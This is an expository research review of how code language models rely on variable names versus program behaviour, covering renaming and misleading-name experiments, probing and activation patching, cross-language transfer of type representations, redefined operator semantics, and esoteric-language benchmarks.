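Misleading names lowered scores by about 3 points on average, compared with 14 for look-alike strings. If the models were mainly guessing from what the names mean, misleading names should have done the most harm. Names that differ by one character make it hard to keep track of which variable is which, and a person tracing the program would have the same trouble. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from mixing up variables rather than from being misled by what their names mean.

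Memorization is another possible reason for the drops. Le, Pham and colleagues gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model answered with the output for the old input, which was now wrong. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and twice with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. Familiar names may help these models recall a specific program and its published answer. The counts are small, and DeepSeek V3 never did this on LiveCodeBench, so memorization can't explain every drop. Some of the drops may be noise. On ClassEval, where one program is worth 2.7 points, Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better with placeholders than with the original names.

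The same study shows why summaries are a bad test of behaviour. GPT-4o recognised a class with its original names as a Minesweeper game. After renaming, it described the grid updates line by line without mentioning the game. Its average score for describing whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7, as judged by a language model. But a line-by-line account can accurately describe what the code does. It leaves out the code's purpose, which people often put only in the names. On LiveCodeBench, where variable names are typically about two characters long, the summary scores changed much less, by between −5.6 and +0.7 points.

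### Results on newer models

Few published renaming tests cover models from 2026. *ALIAS* (2026) tests specifications that models write in TLA+, a language for describing precisely how a system should behave. Claude Opus 4.8 got 30.1% right with the original names, 19.7% with random names and 20.0% with new meaningful names. If the score depended on readable names, it should have been higher with the meaningful names than with the random ones. Familiarity with the original names may explain the drop instead. The scoring may also have contributed, because this grade depends on hidden names that both kinds of renaming replace. A separate grade based on behaviour also showed no clear difference between random names (39.0%) and meaningful ones (37.7%).

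Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, according to the release dates in *3DCodeEdit* (2026), and Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 followed in July and September. Nobody appears to have published a renaming test on models released in the second half of the year. Such a test would need harder programs than LiveCodeBench's, since two of the 2025 models scored 99.3% on those programs before renaming.

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), a case study of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows more clearly how a wrong name and a right description can coexist. The model reconstructed readable JavaScript from deliberately obscured code. One program simulated objects that push each other apart. Before obscuring it, Guzmán Lorenzo renamed the repulsion strength `attraction` and the damping `amplification`. The model corrected such names in exploratory tests on readable code. When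 the code was obscured, it kept wrong names in all eight baseline runs, and in all five runs on a second program, which finds paths through a grid.

In 15 of 17 runs on the first program, the model's code contained a wrong name while a comment or explanation described the operation correctly. For example, it wrote "repulsion force strength" beside `attraction`. Asking the model to check the names against the mathematics didn't help. When asked for a fresh implementation instead, it used `attraction` in one of five runs and `amplification` in none.

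The model kept even implausible false names. It kept `combustion` in place of `repulsion` as reliably as it kept a more plausible name, although it corrected the names when they all came from engineering. It may have treated the task as a translation and kept the names it found, which is a reasonable way to recover someone's source code.

This is good evidence that a model can write a wrong name and still have the right description. It is weaker evidence that the model worked out the behaviour from the code, because force simulations are common and the model may have recognised a familiar idiom. The study also covers only two programs, and its single author judged the comments while knowing which names were false.

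### Human readers

People rely on names too, so a model that relies on a misleading name isn't necessarily reading code differently from people. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) tested this by having 50 computer science students predict the output of short functions with original, uninformative and misleading names. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) then gave the same 20 functions, in Python and JavaScript, to seven small models. The two most accurate models had been trained to reason in writing before answering.

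| Reader | Original | Uninformative | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Beginners | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

Misleading names lowered these two models' scores by 11–12 points and the students' overall score by only 2.5. Beginners lost about 8 points, but they lost nearly as much with uninformative names, so most of their drop seems to have come from losing the helpful names rather than from believing the false ones. The most experienced students did better with misleading names, perhaps because the mismatch made them read more carefully, but that group was small and the improvement could easily be due to chance.

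The comparison is not entirely fair to the models either, because their scores average over many prompts, including some that left almost no room for reasoning. Most of the larger model's loss also came from JavaScript, where its score fell from 58% to 38%, compared with 70% to 65% in Python. Human fallibility is only a partial defence of the models. A competent reader might use names as evidence, but on these programs the two models gave false names more weight than the students did.

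### Tracing names and code inside a model

Wrong answers can't show whether a model missed the relevant code or processed it and followed the name anyway. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used activation patching to try to distinguish the two. They wrote 45 short Python functions and made two versions of each in which the name or comment conflicts with the code. For example, suppose a function is described as checking for even numbers, and its code tests `n % 2 == 0`. One version changes "even" to "odd" and leaves the code alone. The other keeps "even" and changes the `0` to `1`.

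Four models with 7–8 billion parameters predicted the functions' outputs correctly 73–89% of the time when wording and code agreed, and 33–64% of the time when they didn't. Up to 49% of a model's answers to the conflicting versions matched the false wording. Models would be misled less often in ordinary code, because the dataset includes only pairs that misled at least one of the four.

For the patching, the researchers copied activations from a run on one version of a function (the source) into a run on another (the destination), one layer and token at a time. Let m be how strongly the model prefers the source's answer to the destination's. The effect of the copy is

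R = (m_patched − m_destination) / (m_source − m_destination).

If m is 3 in the source run, −1 in the destination run and 1 after patching, then R = (1 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, so copying one location moved the preference halfway. The effects appeared in three places:

1. At the changed word or piece of code, R peaked around layer 2, with a median of 1.01.
2. At a few later tokens that were identical in both versions, it peaked around layers 10–11, with a median of 0.52.
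3. At the last token, from which the model produces its answer, it peaked around layers 23–26, with a median of 1.00.

The first and last results are close to inevitable. At the start of the network, copying the activations of the only changed word turns one input into the other, and near the end, copying the last token's activations copies the answer. The middle result is more informative. In one example, the researchers changed only "even" to "odd", and copying the activations at the unchanged `0` in the parity test also shifted the answer. By the middle layers, the activations at that piece of code contained information from the wording earlier in the prompt.

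Changing the code while keeping the wording fixed gives the same sequence, so the experiment doesn't show separate places for names and execution. Both kinds of information can affect the answer, and they seem to follow similar paths through the model. So a probe that detects "tests for even numbers" at the `0` may be picking up the name, even though `0` is part of the code.

The experiment also doesn't show that a model calculates the true output and then discards it. The code edits often change a single token, and an activation that reflects `1` instead of `0` doesn't have to contain the result of running the function. Researchers could test this by training a probe to read the true output from functions with neutral names, then applying it to the conflicting functions that a model gets wrong. If the probe could still read the true output, and a classifier given only the text couldn't,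 the model would have represented the behaviour but answered from the name. The closest evidence so far is the correct comments beside wrong names in Guzmán Lorenzo's study, but these are text the model wrote, not measurements of its activations.

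## Structure shared across programming languages and across models

Translating a program into another language changes far more than renaming its identifiers does, including the keywords, the punctuation and often the order of elements, but it can preserve the program's behaviour. Researchers can therefore train a probe on activations from one language and test it on another without retraining. A probe trained on Python that also recognises integers in Java can't depend on anything peculiar to Python's syntax. It may still depend on what the two languages share, which for most popular languages is a lot.

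A transferred probe should be compared both with guessing and with a probe trained on the target language. Write x(A→B) for the score of a probe trained on language A and tested on B, and x₀ for the score of guessing. The share of the signal that survives the change of language is

T = (x(A→B) − x₀) / (x(B→B) − x₀).

A T of 1 means that nothing was lost, and a T of 0 means that the probe is useless in the new language.

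### Argument types in Python and Java

For the most direct test, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, generated 90,000 small programs in each of three versions: Java, Python with type annotations, and Python without them. They drew names and literal values at random for each version, so that matching programs never share them exactly. The values have eight types, namely strings, Booleans, integers, floating-point numbers and lists of each. Every program defines two functions and then calls one, with the last part of the function's name missing:

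```
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1

def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)

n = 30328
y = f_?(n)
```

The answer is `f_a`, because `n` is a number and has no length. Gorgone and Carcassi ran the programs through SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) and CodeLlama (7 billion), two models that can fill gaps in code. They trained linear probes to read the right function, the type of the argument and the type of the result from the position where the model predicts the missing part.

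They report selectivity, multiplied by 100. Because their control gives each example its own random label, selectivity here is just accuracy above guessing, with a ceiling of 50 for the two functions and 87.5 for the eight types. (One of their scores for result types is 91, which is above the ceiling they state.)

These are the scores for the argument's type:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | SantaCoder | CodeLlama |
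|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Java | 87 | 87 |
| Unannotated Python | Java | 73 | 47 |
| Unannotated Python | Unannotated Python | 85 | 84 |
| Java | Unannotated Python | 64 | 73 |

The second row matters most because the programs used to train those probes contain no explicit types. The transferred probes keep 84% of the signal for SantaCoder (T = 73/87) and 54% for CodeLlama. CodeLlama's Java activations still contain the type information, since a probe trained on Java recovers it easily. The transferred probes labelled too many values as integers, which could happen if the Java activations are shifted relative to the Python ones, so that the probe's boundaries fall in the wrong places.

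My main doubt about the transfer result is that a probe could transfer by detecting digits or quotation marks, since integers and quoted strings look the same in Python and Java. In `n = 30328`, for example, the digits reveal the type. Randomising the values doesn't help, because a random integer still consists of digits. Lists are a better test, since `["a", "b"]` in Python becomes `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in Java. SantaCoder's transferred probes still separated most of the list types, with a modest increase in confusion between them. This is probably the best evidence in the study for something beyond shared spelling, although the elements inside the lists still look alike in both languages.

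Gorgone and Carcassi also gave variables names that contradict their types, such as `var_str` for an integer. Within unannotated Python, this lowered CodeLlama's score from 84 to 61 and SantaCoder's from 85 to 76. For transfer from Python to Java, CodeLlama's score fell from 47 to 28 and SantaCoder's from 73 to 53. False names interfere with what a probe can read, as well as with models' answers. But at a selectivity of 61, the probe is still right almost three quarters of the time.

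### Reading a type without choosing the function

The probes did much worse at picking the right function. Within unannotated Python, selectivity was 12 for CodeLlama and 4 for SantaCoder, or about 62% and 54% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Within Java, selectivity was 50 and 47, which is close to perfect.

In unannotated Python, the activations contain the argument's type but hardly any information about which function accepts it. A single literal shows that `n` is an integer, but choosing the function also requires working out what each function accepts from its body and matching that to the argument's type. The representation that transfers between languages may be closer to a label for the kind of value than to a working understanding of types.

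The scores for the result's type are consistent with this. In Java and annotated Python, that type appears just before the gap, as in `int y = f_?(n)`, so a high score there is weak evidence. In unannotated Python, selectivity was 44 for CodeLlama and 40 for SantaCoder, or about 56% and 52% correct. A system that had both return types and guessed between the functions would do about as well, so these scores are not clear evidence of partial inference. If the two return types were independent and all eight types were equally common, such a system would be right with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/8, or about 56%.

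The test itself may cause some of the failure. Python doesn't enforce the types the programmer intended. Without annotations, `x + 1` works on a floating-point number as well as on an integer, and `len(xs)` works on any list and on strings. Gorgone and Carcassi made sure that the two functions were meant for different types, but in some programs both calls might run without error, so the text wouldn't determine the answer. Running both calls and keeping only the programs where one fails would fix this.

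Oddly, probes trained to pick the function in unannotated Python scored better on Java (29 for CodeLlama and 16 for SantaCoder) than on Python. They evidently found a direction that distinguishes the two choices, perhaps the letter the model is about to write. The model's choice is usually right in Java but seems close to chance in unannotated Python.

### Repairing type predictions with another language's vector

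Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, used steering to test whether models act on type information. They took real Python and TypeScript programs in which a model correctly filled in a missing type annotation, and edited each program until the model got it wrong. The edits renamed variables, renamed types or deleted other annotations, none of which changes the correct answer. They then averaged the difference in activations between the original prompts p⁺ and the edited prompts p⁻:

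v = mean[A(p⁺) − A(p⁻)].

When all kinds of edit were mixed, adding v to a model's middle layers corrected 50–60% of its TypeScript errors on edited programs that weren't used to compute v. The figure varied across five models. Since v averages over many different types, it can't simply contain the right one, so the model must get that from the program or from memory.

Vectors computed from one language also repaired errors in the other. Lucchetti and Guha's earlier version (2024) gives exact figures for StarCoderBase-1B, a small open model. These are the percentages of Python errors repaired:

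| Edit that caused the error | Python vector | TypeScript vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | 90 | 85 | 10 |
| Annotations removed | 48 | 38 | 20 |
| Variables renamed | 24 | 24 | 17 |
| All edits | 36 | 27 | 16 |

With the random vector as the baseline, T is 0.94 for renamed types and 0.55 for all edits together. Lucchetti and Guha describe cross-language steering as nearly as effective as steering within a language, which is accurate for renamed types but overstates the result for all edits together. The results are weakest for variable names, the convention that matters most here. Even the Python vector repaired only 7 percentage points more errors than a random one. In the other direction, the Python vector repaired 20% of TypeScript errors caused by renamed variables, fewer than the 26% a random vector repaired.

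The choice of languages also makes the test easier. In both Python and TypeScript, a type follows a colon, as in `x: float` and `x: number`, so a learned pattern tied to that syntax would transfer. The edits were also of the same kind in both languages. The vector may cancel the effect of odd placeholder names and bring the activations closer to those for ordinary code. That would restore correct predictions in either language even if the vector had nothing to do with types in particular. Lucchetti and Guha suggested something similar in 2024, attributing the errors to a failure to recognise the task.

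Another problem, as Lucchetti and Guha point out, is that the original files are in most of the models' training data. A nudge towards ordinary code could therefore help a model recall an annotation it saw in training. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can give a wrong answer while having enough information for the right one, and that part of what moves it from the wrong answer to the right one is the same in Python and TypeScript.

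### Shared attention heads and neurons

Other studies look for parts of a model that work across several languages. In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025) examined attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They found heads in each of Llama 2 7B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J 6B that link a variable's name to its declared type in every test program in Python, Java and Go. Java puts the type before the name and the other two put it after, so these heads don't simply look a fixed number of tokens back.

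Probes trained on one language identified types in another with at least 95% accuracy in Llama 2 and GPT-J, and 72–99% in Pythia. When North and colleagues disabled the heads in Llama 2, the accuracy of a probe trained on Python fell from 100% to 65% on Java and to 35% on Go. They don't report what happens after disabling the same number of other heads, so some of this drop may come from general damage to the model. The test code also declares every type, often with the same word across languages, such as `int`. The heads therefore find a type word and copy information from it. This abstracts over word order but doesn't require inferring anything from how a variable behaves.

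Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, scored individual neurons by the average of |a| × |∂L/∂a|, where a is the neuron's activation and L is the model's prediction error. A neuron scores highly if it is active and small changes to it would affect the error. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found 12,087 neurons, 0.88% of the total, with high scores in all of C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. Setting these neurons' activations to zero reduced the share of programming tasks solved to 0% in every language.

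Setting the same number of random neurons to zero also cut performance by 54–77%, and by 49–69% in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The chosen neurons matter more than random ones, but the large effect of zeroing random neurons weakens the evidence for a shared core of programming knowledge. The experiment measured only code, so it is unclear whether a model that solves nothing has lost its programming concepts or just the ability to write coherent text.

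Neurons specific to one language gave more interpretable results. Removing 315 Go neurons from the Llama model lowered its Go score from 34.8% to 4.3% and barely changed its Python score. But removing Llama's Python neurons also cut its JavaScript performance by 78%, while removing Qwen's Python neurons cut its JavaScript performance by about 1%. So how much the same two languages share depends heavily on the model.

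Yin and colleagues also compared whole programs by averaging each program's activations and measuring the cosine similarity between solutions to the same problem in different languages. Similarity was high in the middle layers, which they call "concept layers" and where a probe for grammatical categories did worst. But they don't compare these figures with the similarity of unrelated programs, so the result may only show that all code has similar activations in those layers.

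*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring how often a program is closer to its translation than to any non-matching program. For 581 programs in seven languages, the average reached about 0.9 in the second-to-last layer. However, the programs come from GeeksforGeeks, a teaching site whose translations keep the same structure and variable names. They also keep mostly the same comments in the same order, so a model could match most of the programs by their words alone.

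They also decoded the middle layers by applying the model's final output step to them and reading off the most probable tokens. In 42 translation directions between these languages, English words and keywords from various programming languages became probable before the correct token did. While CodeLlama was translating a loop into Rust, which writes a range as `..`, the decoded words included `range`, `until` and `interval`. This might mean that the middle layers represent a general idea of a range. But the method can only return existing tokens, so it would turn any internal state into its nearest words, whether or not the model represents the idea in English.

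### Conventions that people carry between languages

The larger difficulty is that many programmers use several languages and bring their habits from one to another. The usual update for a running maximum looks almost the same in Java, `if (x > best) best = x;`, as in Python, so a direction that responds to this idiom or to the name `best` would transfer easily between the two languages. Later languages also borrow from earlier ones, which is why `if`, `for`, `while` and `return` appear in so many of them.

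Transfer therefore rules out only the narrowest explanation based on convention, that the model learned habits peculiar to one language. It is weak evidence against the explanation that the model learned habits programmers share across languages. A model can also learn the correspondence between languages directly from examples people wrote, since sites such as GeeksforGeeks publish the same program in several languages.

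Gorgone and Carcassi removed shared names, which deals with part of the problem. *What, Where, and How* (2026) tries to address shared keywords in a comparison of Python and Rust. For Python's `for` loop, it keeps only the neurons that fire whatever the loop runs over (a list, a dictionary or a range, for example). It then separates those that also respond to a check for the token from those that respond only to the construct. This should help distinguish a loop from the word `for`, but neurons that respond to a common way of writing loops would also pass the filter. The cross-language comparison also rests on only seven pairs of constructs.

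Nullability, or whether a variable might hold no value, would be a harder test because languages express it in very different ways. C uses null pointers, Rust uses an explicit option type, and Python uses a special value, `None`. In 2025, dmodel's *How language models understand nullability* tested models of several sizes on 15 small programs and trained a probe to detect whether a model treats a variable as possibly empty. Models handled nullability within a small stretch of code before they could follow it through a whole program, and their internal representation of it developed with size and training. This order would be expected if nearby cues are easier to learn, but it doesn't show how models follow nullability through a whole program.

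The tests use Python's type checker as their standard, so they don't establish that the probe transfers to other languages. Someone could train the probe on Python and test it on C, where the checks look different. Rust would be a weaker test because its option type also uses the word `None`.

### Agreement between different models

Researchers sometimes make a parallel argument about models. If separately trained models arrive at the same representation, the argument goes, they have probably found something real. Huh, Cheung and colleagues gave the best-known version in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which proposes that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data. One of their measures asks whether two models place the same items close together. For an item i, let N_A(i) and N_B(i) be its k nearest neighbours according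 to models A and B. The agreement is

m(i) = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

averaged over all items. If k is 10 and the models share three neighbours, m is 0.3. Better language models agreed more with vision models, although this score only reached about 0.16 out of a possible 1.

Code looks like a favourable case for the hypothesis, because the rules of a language determine what each program does. If behaviour is the reality behind code, more capable code models should group programs more by behaviour. But two models would also agree if both grouped programs by the names they contain. The score m doesn't distinguish these cases unless researchers recompute it on programs with random names and rare idioms.

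The *Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) criticises the Platonic view on similar grounds. *Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular organism perceives it. The paper attributes agreement between systems' representations to overlap in the conditions under which the systems learn, so they need not be approaching a single best description of reality. On this view, a bat and a moth would develop similar representations to the extent that they face similar problems with similar senses.

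Most existing code models learn from public code on GitHub, with much the same architecture and the same next-token objective. Pythia and GPT-J, two of the three models in which North and colleagues found shared heads, learned from the same public collection of text and code, the Pile. The third is Llama 2, and CodeLlama isn't independent of it because its training started from Llama 2's weights. Finding the same structure in all of these models makes a fluke of one training run less likely, but it does little to show whether the structure comes from program behaviour or from a shared corpus.

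The models also differ in ways that a strong version of the Platonic view doesn't predict. When names contradicted types, SantaCoder's probes tended to misclassify integers as floating-point numbers, and CodeLlama's did the reverse. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the link between Python and JavaScript was strong in one model and almost absent in the other. These differences don't refute the view, because the models may be too small or too early to have converged. But the general claim is hard to test if its supporters can always ask for a more capable model.

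### Languages and corpora without a shared author

To remove the confound, researchers need pairs of languages that can express the same behaviour but otherwise share as little as possible. APL, an array language from the 1960s, is a good natural example. Its expression `⌈\nums` lists the largest value so far at each step, so on 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 it gives 3, 3, 4, 4, 5. It has no loop, no comparison followed by an assignment, and no variable called `best`. If a probe trained on Python loops picked out this expression but not the running sum `+\nums`, it could hardly be using a shared idiom.

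Models are trained on little APL, which makes transfer to it hard to test in practice. Lucchetti and Guha left out Typed Racket and Luau, two less common languages with optional types, because models perform very poorly in them. A failed transfer to a rare language would be uninformative for the same reason, unless tests first showed that the model can predict what the program outputs.

| Pair to compare | What it removes | What remains |
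|---|---|---|
| Python and APL | Most shared keywords, idioms and structure | Explanations in English, and people who know both |
| Source code and optimised machine code without names | Names and many source idioms | Patterns from the compiler, and training pages that show both side by side |
| Two invented languages with randomly generated programs | Human names, idioms and choice of programs | Anything the two generators have in common |

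The last pair would extend the Karel experiment. Researchers would invent two languages with no tokens in common and different word orders, generate random programs in each with examples of their inputs and outputs, and train one model on both. The corpus would contain no translations, and the input and output values would be written in different symbols for each language, since the model could otherwise use shared values to match the two. If a probe for program states transferred from one language to the other, neither human habit nor parallel text could explain the transfer.

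The same corpora would test agreement between models. Researchers would train one model on each language and compute m on pairs of programs that do the same thing. They should run the experiment both with a shared architecture and with different ones, because a shared architecture can produce agreement on its own. If the models agreed well above the level for untrained networks, the most likely reason would be the shared behaviour of the programs. That result would fit both hypotheses, since behaviour counts as part of reality on the Platonic view and as a shared learning condition on the Umwelt view. The hypotheses differ more clearly if each corpus contains mostly different behaviours, such as sorting in one and arithmetic in the other. The Platonic hypothesis then predicts that some agreement will remain as the models improve, whereas the Umwelt hypothesis predicts that agreement will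 fall as the overlap in behaviour shrinks.

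## Changing what the symbols mean

Renaming and translation change a program's text but keep its behaviour. Researchers can also do the reverse, keeping the text familiar and changing the rules of the language. Suppose a prompt defines `+` as subtraction and the model must evaluate `2 + 2`. A model that follows the definition answers 0, while one that relies on the usual meaning of `+` answers 4. In ordinary code, learned associations and correct reasoning nearly always lead to the same answer, so researchers can't tell from a right answer which of them produced it. Misleading names create a similar conflict, but they don't change the correct answer as a new rule does.

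### A small language with its rules in the prompt

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, around a cut-down version of C that has whole numbers, conditionals and loops but no functions. Each prompt contains the formal rules of the language and a program, and the model has to give the final value of every variable. An answer counts as correct only if all the values are right. The eleven models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

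The main set of 78 rules is in *small-step* style, which means that each rule performs one tiny piece of a computation. Leaving out a part that keeps track of loops, the rule for adding two numbers is:

if v₃ = v₁ + v₂, then ⟨v₁ + v₂, σ⟩ → v₃.

Here σ is the program's current state, meaning the value of each variable. The condition is ordinary arithmetic, and the arrow means that v₃ replaces the expression.

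In one variant, Thimmaiah and colleagues *swapped* the meanings of paired operators, such as `+` and `-`, `*` and `/`, or `<` and `>`. In another, they *replaced* nearly all operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which is very rare in training text. In the table below, `◇` and `★` stand in for two of those letters.

| Rules in the prompt | Statement | Condition that applies | Final value of `x` |
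|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | `x = 2 + 2` | v₃ = 2 + 2 | 4 |
| Swapped | `x = 2 + 2` | v₃ = 2 − 2 | 0 |
| Swapped | `x = 2 - 2` | v₃ = 2 + 2 | 4 |
| Replaced | `x ◇ 2 ★ 2` | v₃ = 2 + 2 | 4 |

Thimmaiah and colleagues say in one place that the programs were unchanged and in another that they were transformed. The worked example in their prompt suggests that they rewrote each program to keep its behavior the same. The example has slots for the operators but a fixed answer, so the swapped version would read `ans = a - b`, with 10 and 23 as inputs and 33 as the result. If they did rewrite the programs this way, the computation is equally hard under all the rules, and every swapped prompt also demonstrates that `-` now means addition.

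The effect of a rule change is the difference in accuracy A:

Δ = A(changed rules) − A(standard rules).

These are the percentages of correct answers on 162 short programs that people wrote, with random strings in place of meaningful variable names. The last column uses a coarser set of rules in a notation called K. A Δ of zero means the change did no harm.

| Model | No rules | Standard | Replaced | Swapped | Swapped, K notation |
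|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 99 | 79 | 79 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 95 | 63 | 41 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 86 | 7 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 77 | 3 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75 | 77 | 48 | 2 | 3 |

With small-step rules, Δ for swapping is −91 for QwQ 32B, −21 for GPT-5-mini and −1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Difficulty with the notation can't explain most of this, because nearly all the models could match individual rules, including swapped ones, to plain-English descriptions. The paper's title fairly describes most of the models but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which followed the new rules almost perfectly on these programs.

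### Why swapping does more harm than replacing

A replaced symbol has no usual meaning, so the model must use the rules or guess, whereas a swapped symbol has a well-learned meaning that leads to a wrong answer. The model has to suppress that meaning every time the symbol appears, and a single slip can spoil the result. If a model slips independently with probability p at each of n operations, its chance of making no slips is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 0.36 for p = 0.05 and n = 20. A score of 7% over 20 operations would correspond to a slip rate of about 12%, so even QwQ 32B might be following the new rules most of the time.

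The model might equally be ignoring the new rules from the start. The two possibilities would produce different mistakes, since a model that ignores the rules should give exactly the answer ordinary C would. Thimmaiah and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers were of this kind, but one of their results hints at this explanation. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step raised its score under standard rules from 25% to 77%, but its score under swapped rules fell from 5% to 2%. That would happen if the model mostly became better at applying the usual rules.

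The notation also matters far more than habit alone would predict. QwQ 32B scored 7% with small-step rules and 71% with K rules, although the swap was the same. K writes ordinary integer addition as `+Int` to distinguish it from the program's `+`, while the small-step rules use the same signs for both. Under the swapped small-step rules, the condition for `+` is v₃ = v₁ − v₂, and a model that also applied the new meaning of the minus sign there would add instead of subtracting. Part of the failure may therefore come from misreading the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because o3-mini did better with small-step rules than with K rules.

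The results were different for longer programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues also used a random generator to write programs with a median length of 794 lines. On these, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% under standard small-step rules, 47% with replaced symbols and 39% under swapped rules. It lost 22 points without any conflict between old and new meanings, and the conflict accounted for only about 8 more. GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern, scoring 55%, 23% and 17%. Looking up every operator in a long program seems to be hard in itself.

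The replaced symbols also take up more tokens, which roughly doubled the length of these programs. To check whether this lowered accuracy, Thimmaiah and colleagues repeated the test with single-token symbols, and accuracy stayed about as low as before. But they did so only for GPT-4o-mini on the short programs, so length may still explain some of the drop in accuracy on the long ones.

In another task, models listed the rules that a single statement would use. Under small-step rules, swapping changed their scores by only −9 to +7 points. These small changes are limited evidence of what the models can do, since a model can often find the rule for `+` by matching the symbol, without doing any arithmetic.

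### Predicting errors under new rules

Predicting every final value can take a long calculation, so a low score may not mean that a model failed to follow the rules. In September 2026, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues published a follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, in which models had to predict only whether a program runs successfully or stops with an error and, if it stops, which rule it breaks. They took 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty versions of each. The faults were a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder operation (`%`) by zero, and an undeclared variable. They tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

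On the human-written programs, replacing symbols hurt accuracy more than swapping operators, the reverse of the earlier result. The median loss was 32 points with replaced symbols and 19 with swapped operators. This is probably because replacement hides `break`, `continue` and `while`, which swapping leaves unchanged, and detecting two of the five faults depends on recognising those words. Marinov and colleagues found that replacing symbols reduced accuracy more on these two faults than on the other three. Stronger models did better. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 98% with standard small-step rules, 88% with replaced symbols and 71% with swapped operators, so swapping hurt it more than replacement, as in the earlier study.

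A model can get a respectable score under the swapped rules without accounting for the swap, because five of the test's six equally common cases (the valid programs and four of the faults) have nearly the same answer under both sets of rules. The exception is division by zero. If the faulty line was `a = 3045 / 0`, the rewritten version reads `a = 3045 * 0`, which is harmless under the usual rules and an error under the new ones. A model that caught every ordinary error but always applied the usual rules would score about 5/6, or 83%. The highest score under the swapped rules was 81%, and the models with nearly perfect standard scores mostly lost about 20 points.

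Models that ignored the swap would produce figures like these, although other mistakes could add up to the same total. Marinov and colleagues do report lower accuracy on division by zero under swapped rules, and the most common error of two of the three strongest models on human-written programs was to declare a faulty program valid. A better test would use only faults whose status depends on the new rules.

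### Unfamiliar languages

Swapped rules put old and new meanings in direct conflict. Tests in rare programming languages mostly avoid this conflict and show whether a model can work with rules it has seldom encountered. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five "esoteric" languages, invented as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has eight commands that act on a strip of memory cells. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a two-dimensional grid. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Shakespeare programs look like plays, and Unlambda builds everything out of functions.

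The benchmark has 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The strongest models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, five models scored between 0% and 11.2%, even though the prompt included the language's documentation. None solved a problem above the easiest of four difficulty levels. Giving the models three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

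The errors GPT-5.4 made at its highest reasoning setting (xhigh) differed by language. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of its programs were not valid code. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most were valid, but many gave the wrong output, for example because they moved one memory cell too far.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap to unfamiliarity, and the languages are rare. GitHub has 684,596 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare. But these languages are also difficult by design. A good programmer who had just read the Brainfuck manual would struggle to write a sorting program by hand, so a low score doesn't show that a model has only memorised Python.

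The June 2026 follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), makes this objection much stronger. It tested models on the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. This time the models worked as agents that could edit files, keep them from one problem to the next, and run programs any number of times. An agent solved a problem if one of up to three submissions passed six hidden tests. The second column gives GPT-5.4 xhigh's best result from the earlier study, and the later columns give the percentage of problems that agents solved.

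| Language | GPT-5.4 xhigh, earlier study | GPT-5.4 xhigh | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81.3 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 100 | 87.5 | 70.0 | 7.5 |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2 | 100 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 5.0 |
| Brainfuck | 6.2 | 98.8 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |

GPT-5.4 xhigh missed one problem out of 320, so these languages leave almost no room to measure newer models.

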